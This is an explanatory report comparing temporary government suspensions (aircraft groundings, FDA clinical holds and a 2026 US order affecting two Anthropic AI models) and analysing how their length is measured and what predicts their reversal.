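# Temporary government suspensions of technologies and what predicts their reversal

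## What a temporary suspension is and how its length is counted

A temporary suspension is a government act that halts a product, service or activity already in use or under way, and that the government presents as temporary. Aviation authorities ground aircraft, drug regulators stop trials, and energy ministries halt drilling or shut down reactors. More recently, governments have suspended social media apps, cryptocurrency exchanges and AI models. Some suspensions end within days, others last for years, and a few never end, although nobody announced a permanent ban.

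Two recent halts each lasted 18 days. On 6 January 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded the Boeing 737-9 after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The FAA gave the aircraft a way to return to service on 24 January. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

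The products, dangers and legal powers had little in common, and the match may be a coincidence. But other halts that governments called temporary have lasted more than a year, and neither of these lasted nearly that long. Explaining the difference requires first deciding which halts to compare and how to measure their length.

### What counts as a suspension

A suspension applies to a product already in use, which separates it from a refusal to approve. A clinical hold can fall into either category. *IND Application Procedures*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a hold as an order either to delay a proposed drug trial or to suspend an ongoing one. Only a hold on an ongoing trial is a suspension, because a hold on a proposed trial does not take the drug away from anyone who already had it.

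The government also has to present the halt as temporary, which separates it from a permanent ban. The FAA called its grounding of the 737-9 an "interim action" in *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024), and barred each aircraft from flying until its operator had inspected and repaired it by an approved method. A government can call a halt temporary and then never lift it, so the label has to come from what the authority announced at the start, not from how long the halt lasted. Reclassifying every endless suspension as a ban would leave only short suspensions, without explaining why they were short.

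In a voluntary withdrawal, the firm makes the decision and sets the terms. Alaska Airlines grounded all 65 of its 737-9 MAX aircraft on the evening of the accident, before the FAA had acted. The next day it returned 18 of them to service because they had recently had thorough door-plug inspections, but it had to withdraw them again when the FAA's order arrived, according to company statements in Flightradar24's *The 737-9 MAX grounding*. The government suspension therefore began on 6 January, though some of the aircraft had stopped flying the night before.

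Recalls are harder to distinguish from suspensions. According to the FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions*, a firm may recall a product on its own initiative, at the agency's request or under its order. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a drug recall concerns a product that the FDA considers to be in violation of the law, whereas a suspension can rest on an unconfirmed suspicion. For AI the two ideas overlap more. The definition of a recall in the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers "disabling the use" of a system, which is what happens when a provider withdraws a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic also used the word in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), where it objected to "recalling a commercial model". A recall can also be a suspension if a government orders it and says that it is temporary.

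Sometimes a government only makes a request, and the firm complies. Under *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, what the FDA tells a company about a drug trial is "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with it. The FAA made the same distinction in January 2024, when it grounded the 737-9 but only "encouraged" airlines to inspect the older 737-900ER, which has the same door plug. In June 2026 the AI company OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the US government had asked it to, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

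The definition excludes government requests to stop, because they cannot be counted in the same way as orders. A request usually has no date on which it takes legal effect, nobody formally lifts it, and a court has no order to strike down. But a firm that agrees to a request may lose as many days as a firm under an order. Because requests are left out, a tally of suspensions understates how often governments stop things.

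### Three dates and the lengths they give

Every suspension has a day when the order takes effect, a day of formal lifting, when the authority withdraws or ends the order, and a day of practical return, when people can use the product again. Its length can be counted to either of the last two days, and these two lengths are seldom the same.

| Product | Order in force | Formal lifting | First practical return |
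|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-9 | 6 January 2024 | 24 January 2024 (18 days) | 26 January 2024 (20 days) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 (18 days) | 1 July 2026 (19 days) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 (18 days) | 26 June 2026 at the earliest, for some US organisations (14 days) |

Even these dates depend on the researcher's choices. The 737-9 order bound each airline as soon as the airline received it. The version in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, took effect only on 18 January, for anyone who had not been notified directly. A researcher who relied on that version would count six days.

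The end date is harder to determine, because the FAA did not withdraw the order on 24 January. The FAA's *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51*, a letter to Boeing, approved a way of complying with the order and left the rest of it in force. It also replaced an earlier approval of 8 January. Had that first approval stood, the halt would have lasted two days. For an order of this kind, the reasonable end date is the day the authority approves a way to return to service that remains in force, which was 24 January.

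The date of practical return is even harder to pin down, because a technology can return in stages. The first flight with paying passengers left Seattle on 26 January, according to CNN's *First Boeing 737 Max 9 with passengers flies after three-week grounding* (2024). But each of the 171 grounded aircraft had to be inspected before it could fly again, so the fleet returned plane by plane. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services before other companies' cloud platforms, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, four days before the suspension was formally lifted.

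In these 18-day halts, the first practical return came one to four days after formal lifting. For a firm that has to rehire staff or win back permits, the delay could be longer than the suspension itself. Although users care about practical return, formal lifting is the better basis for comparing cases because there is usually a dated document for it. Durations therefore run from the day the order takes effect to the day it is formally lifted.

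### Suspensions that have not ended

Some suspensions are still in force when researchers measure their length, so only a minimum length is known. Leaving these cases out badly biases the result.

In an invented set of ten suspensions, six have ended, after 10, 15, 20, 30, 60 and 90 days, and four are still running, at 400, 700, 1,000 and 1,500 days. The six finished suspensions have an average length of 37.5 days and a median, or middle value, of 25. Including the other four at their current lengths raises the average to at least 382 days, and it will keep rising until the last one ends. The median of all ten is 75 days, and it won't change, because the four unfinished suspensions have already outlasted the six finished ones. This is a good reason to prefer medians. Recording the four as if they had ended today is also a mistake, though a smaller one than dropping them.

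A second way to use unfinished cases is to ask what share of the suspensions still in force on a given day end soon afterwards. Statisticians call this rate the hazard. In the invented set, four of the ten suspensions ended in the first 30 days, one of the remaining six ended in the next 30, and one of the remaining five ended by day 90. None of the last four ended in the 310 days that followed. Each unfinished case counts among those still in force for as long as it has been observed.

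This fall in the rate at which suspensions are lifted has two possible explanations. Suspensions may get harder to lift as they age, because people learn to live without the product and the firm loses the means to bring it back. Or each suspension's chance of being lifted may stay the same over time, but the easy cases are lifted early and the hard ones remain. Telling these explanations apart requires knowledge of the individual cases as well as the rates.

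### How a suspension ends

A suspension ends most simply when someone finds and repairs the fault and the regulator verifies the repair. It may also end when the firm meets conditions the authority has set, which may go well beyond the original fault or have little to do with it. A court may strike down the order, or the government may change its mind because the evidence was weaker than it had thought or because the politics changed. The suspension may also become permanent, or the product may be discontinued while the order is still in place.

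Real suspensions end for a mix of these reasons. When the US government lifted the order on Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's promises to address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan. That looks like a case of conditions being met. But Anthropic had also built a new filter that, by its account, blocks the reported way around the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases, which looks like a verified fix. The company had also shown that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and if that persuaded officials, then the government changed its mind. It is hard to tell from outside which of these was decisive.

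A hold on a drug trial can have several outcomes under FDA rules. The agency lets the trial resume once the company has corrected the deficiencies or otherwise satisfied the agency. It can also terminate the company's permission to test the drug, but generally only after trying to resolve the matter informally or, where appropriate, through a hold. A hold is therefore sometimes a step toward termination. If every trial of a drug stays on hold for a year or more, the agency may move the application to inactive status, which leaves the drug out of testing without banning it.

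A product abandoned during its suspension needs a separate category. If a company gives up after three months, a careless count would record a three-month suspension, making the worst outcome for the firm look like a fairly quick return.

### Why regulators wait

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has done much of the theoretical work on how long regulators take to say yes. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled a drug regulator that watches harm accumulate in trials:

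X(t) = µt + σz(t)

X(t) is the harm observed by time t, µ is the drug's true danger, and σz(t) is noise, where z(t) is random with mean zero and variance t. Dividing X(t) by t gives an estimate of the danger with a typical error of σ/√t. Each extra month of data therefore reduces the error, but by less than the month before. The error after four months is half the error after one month, and it doesn't halve again until month sixteen.

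The regulator in the model wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public, so it treats approval as a step it cannot reverse without harming that reputation. It approves only once the benefits appear to outweigh both the danger and the value of what it could still learn by waiting. Firms and organised patients push for faster approval by making delay politically damaging.

Critics of the FDA make the same point more heatedly. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* contrasts a child who dies from an approved drug, and whose parents appear on television, with a child who dies for want of a drug the agency has not yet allowed, and whose family will probably never know that the drug could have helped. It quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official whose team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's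 supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

That is one man's recollection, in an essay hostile to the agency. But Carpenter, whose book Miller reviewed critically, also treats fear of criticism as central. "The problem is that the FDA is going to get criticized," he said in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

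All of this concerns first approvals. Lifting a suspension differs in ways that push regulators in opposite directions. The harm from delay is easier to see than it is for a drug nobody has taken, because people who already had the product know what they have lost. An airline can calculate what a parked aircraft costs, and users of a withdrawn AI model notice the same day. Lifting is also easier to undo. Lutnick, for example, kept the right to reimpose the restrictions on Anthropic. On the other hand, the regulator has already seen one failure, and a second one after it had declared the product safe would look much worse. When the FAA asked Boeing for more data a week into the grounding, its administrator said, "Our only concern is the safety of American travelers" (FAA, *For the Safety of American Travelers*, 2024). That statement addresses the risk of approving an unsafe aircraft but not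 the harm of grounding a safe one for too long. The agency still approved the return twelve days later.

Another difference, which may matter most, is that a halted product produces no new record of use. While an aircraft is grounded, the regulator gets no data from ordinary flights and can learn only from inspections and tests. If there is nothing to test, its estimate of the danger doesn't change, so an official who was unwilling to lift the order on the first day has no new reason to lift it a year later.

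### What might make a suspension short or long

Eight hypotheses seem plausible enough to check against cases. The two 18-day halts cannot show which of them are correct, because several applied to both.

1. The cause is known and someone can test the fix. The FAA (2024) could ask airlines to check specific bolts, guide tracks and fittings. If the root cause is unknown, no inspection can show that it has gone.

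2. The conditions of return are in writing. Those for the 737-9 were in the order from the first day, while Anthropic complained that the letter it received gave no specific details of the government's concern. A firm that knows the conditions can start work at once, and an authority that has published them may find it awkward to add more.

3. Few bodies have to agree. The FAA's letter to Boeing settled the matter only for the FAA's own order, since the agency has no power to approve compliance with another country's. Each extra body is one more that can say no or simply be slow.

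4. The halt is costly and there are no good substitutes. In Carpenter's model the first drugs for a disease win approval faster than later ones, even if the later ones are better, because patients who have nothing press harder.

5. The regulator trusts the firm. Carpenter's result is slightly different, and odder: firms that the regulator knows well get quicker decisions even if their safety record is below average. What helps them is that the regulator is less uncertain about them. Size may also affect the mistakes. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, a later model, found that with short testing a regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms and to reject good ones from small firms. With long testing the pattern reverses.

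6. A court can review the order. A judge may end the halt, and the prospect of one may push a government to settle early. It could also work the other way, if officials prefer to defend an order in court for months than to be seen retreating.

7. There is a deadline. The FDA must answer a company's complete response to a clinical hold within 30 days, though the answer may be that the hold stays. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that once deadlines come up, investors and patient groups begin to weigh in. A time limit, a date on which the order lapses unless someone renews it, is stronger, because then it takes a decision to continue the halt and none to end it.

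8. The motive is safety and not leverage. If a government is using the halt to get something else from the firm, proof of a repair will not end it, and a concession might end it overnight. This is the hardest of the eight to observe, since a government that wants leverage has every reason to talk about safety.

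## Aircraft groundings from the DC-10 to the MD-11

Since 1979 the Federal Aviation Administration has grounded at least five airliner models, for periods ranging from 18 to 616 days. The agency changed a good deal over those decades, but its powers and job stayed much the same, so differences between regulators can explain little of the variation in how long the groundings lasted.

| Aircraft | Deaths | Order in force | Formal lifting | Length | Cause, as known at lifting |
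|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | 273 | 6 June 1979 | 13 July 1979 | 37 days | Maintenance damage, before the final accident report |
| Boeing 787 | 0 | 16 January 2013 | 26 April 2013 | 100 days | Battery fires of unknown origin |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 616 days | Flight-control software, plus faults found later |
| Boeing 737-9 | 0 | 6 January 2024 | 24 January 2024 | 18 days | Door plug not secured, reason not yet established |
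| MD-11 | 15 | 8 November 2025 | By 10 May 2026 | At most 183 days | Failed bearing, before the final accident report |

Groundings that followed more deaths did not always last longer. The FAA grounded the DC-10 for 37 days after 273 people died, and the 787 for 100 days after two battery failures that killed nobody. In every case, it lifted the grounding before the last of the final accident reports was published.

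### Three ways to ground an aircraft

The FAA usually grounds aircraft by issuing an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding rule about an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments, but they can skip these steps for "good cause". The FAA did so in its MD-11 directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), citing the severity of the danger.

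The same text authorized one official, the manager of the FAA's Continued Operational Safety Branch, to end the halt. The directive has no end date and, as with the 737-9, can stay in force after the fleet is flying again, because the manager only has to approve a method of inspection and repair. The FAA can instead replace the directive with one that prescribes a particular repair, as it did for the 787.

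The FAA grounded the 737 MAX with an emergency order of prohibition, which forbids operators to fly the aircraft and leaves the repair for later. The head of the FAA has to rescind such an order. For the MAX, the FAA paired the rescission with a new directive listing everything operators had to change. It had grounded the aircraft without public comment, but it put a draft of the directive out for 45 days of comment before letting the aircraft fly again.

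Suspending the type certificate is the harshest of the three on paper. This certificate is the FAA's approval of the design, and each aircraft's permission to fly depends on it. The manufacturer can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents. To restore the certificate, the FAA has to be willing to say again that the design is sound, which is a broader claim than approving an inspection.

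The FAA used this severe instrument on the DC-10, whose grounding was the second-shortest of the five. Groundings under emergency directives lasted 18 days, 100 days and about six months. The choice of instrument affects who must sign and what they sign, but it does not seem to determine how long a grounding lasts.

### The DC-10 and a maintenance shortcut

On 25 May 1979 the left engine of an American Airlines DC-10 tore away during take-off from Chicago, taking with it the pylon that holds the engine under the wing and about three feet of the wing's leading edge. All 271 people aboard and two on the ground died, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on the later MD-11 crash, which lists the Chicago accident as a similar event. A three-engined aircraft should survive the loss of one engine, but the damage caused the left wing's slats, panels that give extra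 lift at low speed, to retract. The crew slowed to the speed prescribed for an engine failure, and at that speed the left wing stalled, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*.

The FAA grounded the DC-10 in stages, at first only until airlines had checked the pylons. Soon after the aircraft returned to service, investigators began to suspect that the checks themselves could cause damage. Under the manufacturer's manual, mechanics were supposed to remove the engine and then the pylon, but some airlines saved time by lowering both together on a forklift. The operation had a tolerance of a sixteenth of an inch, and a knock could damage the mounting. The FAA then grounded only the aircraft inspected in this way. Twelve days after the crash, its administrator, Langhorne Bond, abandoned partial measures and suspended the type certificate, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*,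 which put the airlines' losses at $5 million a day.

By then, according to The Air Current, inspectors had found cracks in other pylons, and a passengers' association had sued to force a grounding that the FAA opposed. The two partial groundings had ended quickly because they depended on inspections. Nobody knew yet whether the inspections were part of the problem.

The FAA restored the certificate on 13 July, ending the full grounding, because it had concluded that the aircraft met its standards and that careless maintenance had caused the damage. By then it had a well-supported explanation and a remedy that mechanics could apply at once, which was to stop using the forklift and inspect the pylons properly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) credits the return to the NTSB's finding on maintenance, but this doesn't quite fit the dates, because the NTSB did not adopt its *Aircraft Accident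 Report* (1979) until 21 December. The NTSB also faulted the design for being so easy for mechanics to damage. That criticism came too late to affect the 37-day grounding, though it looks more important after what happened to the MD-11.

### The 787 and a fire nobody could explain

On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later another battery began to smoke aboard an All Nippon Airways 787 over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Boeing had estimated during certification that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. The FAA grounded the 787 on 16 January, and the other countries with 787s followed, grounding all 50 then in service.

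Investigators could see that one of the battery's eight cells had short-circuited internally, overheated and set off its neighbours, a chain reaction called thermal runaway. Neither the American nor the Japanese investigators could find out why the first cell had failed. The fire had destroyed much of the evidence, and laboratory work on surviving cells did not settle the question. If the FAA had insisted on a root cause, it would have had to keep the 787 grounded for at least another year and a half, because the NTSB still could not name one when it finished its report in late 2014.

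Boeing's engineers instead listed about 80 ways a cell might fail and redesigned the battery to make each less likely, adding insulation between the cells and a charger that kept them within narrower limits. They then assumed that a cell would fail anyway, so they put the battery in a sealed steel box that would starve a fire of oxygen, with a pipe through the aircraft's skin to carry smoke overboard. Boeing tested the box by deliberately making cells fail inside it.

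The FAA approved the test plan on 12 March and the design on 19 April. Its directive of 26 April let operators fly the aircraft once they had installed the modification. The regulator in Japan, where airlines owned almost half the fleet, cleared the aircraft the same day. Ethiopian Airlines resumed passenger flights on 27 April, and the Japanese airlines followed about a month later.

In January 2014 a battery cell overheated in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport. The battery's enclosure contained the damage, and a vent pipe carried the smoke out of the aircraft. One incident on the ground is modest evidence, but it is relevant because the enclosure worked even though nobody had established why the cells were failing.

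Containment can substitute for a diagnosis only when engineers know the most harm a failure could do. A battery holds a known amount of energy in a known place, so they can build a box to withstand the worst failure and test it by deliberately causing that failure. This is harder when a failure can act through many parts of a system, or when nobody knows how to trigger it in a test. Containment also doesn't help engineers understand the original fault. The best objection to the 787's return was that if Boeing and the FAA had been so wrong about the battery, they might have been wrong about other systems.

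The FAA took that objection seriously, but it let the 787 return to service before it had an answer. It had announced a review of the aircraft's critical systems before the grounding, and it published the results in March 2014, almost a year after the return. The review found the design sound.

### Why the 737 MAX took 616 days

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, MCAS, a software function Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, responded to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots could not stop it in time. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA, which issued its order on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes.

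The basic flaw was therefore understood. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and can never push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. As with the 787, part of the repair contains the failure, so it works whatever causes a sensor to go wrong. This was fortunate because Lion Air's sensor had been wrongly calibrated, while American and Ethiopian investigators never agreed on what broke the Ethiopian Airlines sensor.

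On 16 May 2019, day 64 of the grounding, Boeing announced that it had finished the new software. The MAX did not return to service that summer, so knowing the cause and having a fix were not enough to end the grounding.

In June 2019, FAA pilots testing failures in a simulator found that a faulty microprocessor in the 737 MAX's flight-control computer could also drive the nose down, and that an ordinary crew might not recover quickly enough. To fix this, Boeing had to rework how the aircraft's two computers checked each other. Later reviews found wiring that ran too close together and could short-circuit, and then a software problem at start-up. Each discovery strengthened the case for searching further. Engineers who had started with one faulty function were now, in effect, certifying the flight controls again. The FAA and Boeing completed their certification test flights on 1 July 2020,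 day 476 of the grounding. The training review, public comments and final paperwork took another 140 days.

Pilot training was also a factor. Boeing had sold the MAX partly on the promise that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training, and it kept that position until January 2020, when it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The FAA then had to decide what the training should include, and it tested the training in September 2020 with airline crews and regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union.

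The effect of the inquiries on the aircraft's return is harder to judge. The US Justice Department was investigating whether Boeing had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a House committee spent 18 months investigating the aircraft's design and certification. Neither could block the return. The criminal case was settled in January 2021, seven weeks after the grounding ended, so settling it was not a condition for lifting the grounding. But the committee's September 2020 report blamed both Boeing and the FAA, the latter for leaving too much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and after months of hearings FAA officials could hardly have relied on Boeing's assurances to approve the aircraft.

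In response, the FAA took over issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX in November 2019, which Boeing's staff had been doing on its behalf. In December its administrator told Boeing's chief executive that the company's forecasts of a return were unrealistic and looked like an attempt to hurry the FAA. The agency took much longer to regain trust in Boeing than to return the aircraft to service. It handed back some of the certificate work only in 2025, more than six years after the crashes, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. When it certified the smallest version, the MAX-7, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) stressed that it had performed or directly reviewed much of the important work.

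The pandemic also reduced the pressure for a quick decision. From March 2020 airlines were parking aircraft that regulators had not grounded, so a grounded MAX cost them far less. The pandemic slowed the work too, and the European regulator's pilots made their test flights from Vancouver because of travel restrictions.

The 787 and 737 MAX groundings differed largely because of when the FAA looked for other problems. In 2013 it let the 787 fly again while it was still looking, but in 2019 it required the search to be finished before the MAX could return. The stricter choice is easy to defend after two crashes and 346 deaths, and the simulator fault suggests it was right, but it left the work required for return without a definite endpoint.

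### When national authorities disagree

Each country decides whether the aircraft on its own register may fly. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, countries generally recognise one another's certificates, and most had relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft. A grounding gives them reason to question that arrangement, because the authority that approved the design has admitted a problem with it.

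In 1979 the FAA suspended the DC-10's certificate and barred foreign-registered DC-10s from American airspace. Almost all airlines abroad had voluntarily stopped flying the aircraft, according to Time, but European authorities soon drew up their own inspections and returned their DC-10s to service before the FAA did. British, German and Swiss airlines challenged the ban in court. The D.C. Circuit ruled for them in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981), about two years after the ban had ended. It held that the treaty lets a country close its airspace when conditions on the ground make entry dangerous, but not "because of doubts about the airworthiness of particular foreign aircraft", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Court says FAA exceeded authority in DC-10 ban* reported.

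With the MAX, foreign regulators acted before the FAA. China grounded it on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, and the Europeans barred foreign-registered MAXs as well as their own. The FAA's order on 13 March also barred foreign-registered MAXs from American airspace, which seems to conflict with the 1981 ruling. But by then almost no foreign airline wanted to fly the aircraft, so none had a reason to sue.

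Regulators disagreed about when to lift the grounding. Brazil, which had taken part in the joint evaluation of pilot training, cleared the MAX a week after the FAA. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cleared it on 27 January 2021, 70 days after the FAA. China's regulator cleared it on 2 December 2021, 379 days after the FAA and 997 days after its own grounding. The MAX's suspension was therefore more than 50% longer in China than in the United States.

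Europe seems to have spent its extra 70 days mostly on independent review. EASA had said in 2019 that it would examine the flight controls itself, and its terms for lifting the grounding differed slightly from the FAA's. It let crews silence a stall warning that they knew to be false, temporarily barred certain precision approaches, and got Boeing's agreement to develop a further check on the sensor readings. EASA would hardly have needed to work out changes to cockpit procedure if its only aim had been to embarrass Washington or protect Airbus.

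China's gap is much harder to interpret. Its regulator had published reasonable conditions: approved design changes, proper pilot training, and clear findings from the crash investigations. But it cleared the aircraft a year before Ethiopia published its final report, so it evidently did not apply the last condition strictly. Relations with the United States were also poor, and in September 2021 the US commerce secretary accused the Chinese government of stopping its airlines from buying Boeing aircraft.

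After the clearance, another 407 days passed before a Chinese airline carried passengers on a MAX, on 13 January 2023. Airworthiness was no longer keeping the MAX on the ground in China, but politics may not explain the whole delay. Airlines had to modify aircraft and train pilots, and strict pandemic controls had emptied the domestic market.

### The 737-9 and the MD-11 under the same kind of order

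The FAA grounded the 737-9 in 2024 and the MD-11 in 2025 with almost identical wording. The 737-9 grounding lasted 18 days, and the MD-11 grounding lasted up to ten times as long.

Nobody died in the 737-9 accident. The FAA let the aircraft return to service on 24 January 2024, before the NTSB reported on 6 February that the four bolts meant to hold the door plug in place were apparently missing when the jet left Boeing's factory. The FAA could act before that finding because a mechanic could take off a cabin panel and see whether the bolts were there. It had airlines inspect 40 aircraft first, studied the results, and then approved the method for the rest. The fleet did not have to wait for the FAA to find out why the factory had shipped a jet without the bolts. The agency pursued that question separately by auditing Boeing and capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month.

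The MD-11 is a three-engined freighter developed from the DC-10. On 4 November 2025, the left engine and pylon of a UPS MD-11 separated during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew and 12 people on the ground. UPS stopped flying the type on 7 November on Boeing's recommendation, and the FAA grounded it the next day. On 14 November, the FAA extended the order to the DC-10 and the MD-10, a converted DC-10, because their pylons are similar to the MD-11's. Together, the two orders covered 167 American aircraft.

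Each pylon hangs at the rear from two metal lugs around a spherical bearing. NTSB investigators quickly found that the bearing's outer ring had broken and that both lugs had fatigue cracks, which grow a little with every flight. Boeing had known for years that these rings could fail, and in a 2011 letter to operators it had judged that this would not endanger a flight, FlightGlobal reported. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for the FAA and the NTSB, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that McDonnell Douglas, which built the aircraft, had reached the opposite conclusion about the same failure in 1980. He added that American had taken the engine off the Chicago DC-10 to inspect that bearing.

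Officials from Boeing and the FAA admitted at hearings in May 2026 that they had misunderstood the risk (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*). Operators had reported at least ten earlier failures of the bearing or the parts that hold it. Even so, the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to extend the interval for the detailed inspection from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The UPS aircraft had made 21,043 flights, so its inspection was overdue under the old interval but not due for years under the new one.

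Besides finding cracks, the regulator and the manufacturer had to redo a mistaken safety judgement about a part that mechanics cannot see without removing the engine. Bloomberg Government's *MD-11 Grounding After Crash May Linger on 'Invasive' Checks* (2025) quoted an internal memo at Western Global Airlines, a small Florida cargo carrier, which described the coming inspections as "highly invasive" and said the halt would likely last an "undeterminable period". *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs* (Lee, 2026) reported that UPS found the ring had slipped out of place on three of its 26 remaining MD-11s, so the problem could hardly be treated as a defect in one aircraft.

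Like the 787's fix, this one does not require a full explanation of why the rings break. Operators must install a new part developed by FedEx and Boeing before they fly, and replace the bearing every 4,000 flights. Earlier rules did not require a close inspection until a bearing had flown many times that number. The FAA relied on these measures rather than on the NTSB's final report, which Funk wrote might not appear until early 2027.

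The FAA announced its approval on 11 May 2026, in a statement quoted in *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* (Transport Topics). FedEx had already flown a test on Saturday 9 May and its first two cargo flights the next day (Kulisch, *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*). The approval therefore came no later than 10 May, 183 days after the first order. No foreign authority delayed the approval. After UPS retired its fleet, the only airlines with MD-11s were FedEx and Western Global, both American.

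On 24 April McGarvey (2026), the congressman for Louisville, urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently, citing at least ten aircraft destroyed in accidents since 1990. He said that UPS had retired its MD-11 fleet over safety concerns, but in the earnings release he cited, UPS (2026) said it did so to modernise its fleet faster. The approval came just over two weeks after his letter.

Whether MD-11s returned to service depended on their owner. UPS finished retiring its MD-11s before the end of 2025, less than eight weeks into the grounding, and wrote off $137 million after tax. Those aircraft count as abandoned during the suspension, not as returned after 183 days. Western Global, which had furloughed pilots in November, test-flew one of its 14 MD-11s on 21 May and put it back to work two days later. The other 13 were still idle then, according to ch-aviation.

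FedEx brought its MD-11s back gradually as it replaced the bearings and retrained the pilots. By early December 2026 it was using 24 of its 28, according to the German trade report *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026). If Western Global has not brought back any more of its own, about 25 of the 69 MD-11s that the three airlines owned after the crash have returned to service.

FedEx helped design the repair because it needed the capacity and had no quick replacement for the aircraft, and its grounding ended in May. For UPS, which had other freighters and had already been planning to modernise, the same order with the same conditions of return became permanent in practice.

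After FedEx returned its MD-11s to service, one ran off the end of a runway in Miami on 25 November 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FedEx MD-11 Overruns Runway in Miami*), though that is a different kind of accident from losing an engine. Six days later, Reuters reported that FedEx had ordered 16 new Boeing freighters and would retire its MD-11s by 2032 (*FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement*, 2026).

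## Halted drug trials, vaccines and medicines

The FAA has grounded too few airliner models to establish what is typical, but the FDA stops several hundred drug trials a year, which is enough to compare them. Halts of medicines and vaccines already in general use are much rarer and often pose a harder problem. A vaccine can't be redesigned as quickly as a faulty aircraft part can be replaced, so the regulator may have to decide whether to bring back the same product with the same risks.

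### How a clinical hold works

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA can hold a Phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people, on any of five grounds:

- The drug exposes participants to an unreasonable and significant risk.
- The investigators lack the right qualifications.
- The brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading or incomplete.
- The application contains too little information to judge the risk.
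- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease but excludes men or women who could have children, because of possible harm to fertility or a fetus.

The FDA can also object to a Phase 2 or 3 trial, which tests whether a drug works, if the trial's design clearly cannot meet its objectives.

The FDA can hold a drug trial because it doesn't know enough. This has no close equivalent in aviation, where the FAA grounds an aircraft because it has found an unsafe condition. The company then has to supply the evidence, and it can do much of that work without giving the drug to people, by running animal studies, testing batches or rewriting the trial plan. The FDA can therefore learn more while the trial is on hold.

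Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the company before issuing a hold. The director of the division that reviews the drug gives the order, by telephone if necessary, and the agency must explain it in writing within 30 days. The company stops enrolling patients, and those already in the trial stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue. A full hold stops every trial of the drug under that application, while a partial hold stops only some of the work, such as one trial.

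To get the hold lifted, the company must send a complete response that addresses every deficiency in the letter. The FDA then has 30 days to answer, and it must give reasons whether it lifts the hold or keeps it. The same division director usually decides. In its report on user fees for fiscal year 2025, the FDA set a target of answering 90% of these responses on time.

If the FDA misses its deadline for answering a company's response to a clinical hold, the trial still cannot resume until the agency allows it. The company has no deadline for preparing its response, and it has to prepare another if the FDA rejects the first. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained that after several rounds of questions "some trials never go off clinical hold", according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023).

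### How long holds last

| Holds counted | Number | Share lifted | Typical length, if lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applications to the FDA's drug centre, fiscal year 2013 | 125 | 51% within a year | Median 111 days |
| Publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs, 2016–2021 | 39 | Not known | Median 74 days for toxicity, 108 days for manufacturing |
| Publicly announced holds on cell and gene therapies, 2020–2022 | 33 | About 80% by the end of the study | Average 6.2 months |

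The first group is the most complete because it covers every new application in one year. The FDA put 125 of the 1,410 applications (8.9%) on hold in the first 30 days. These holds kept trials from starting rather than suspending trials already under way, but the procedure for lifting them is the same.

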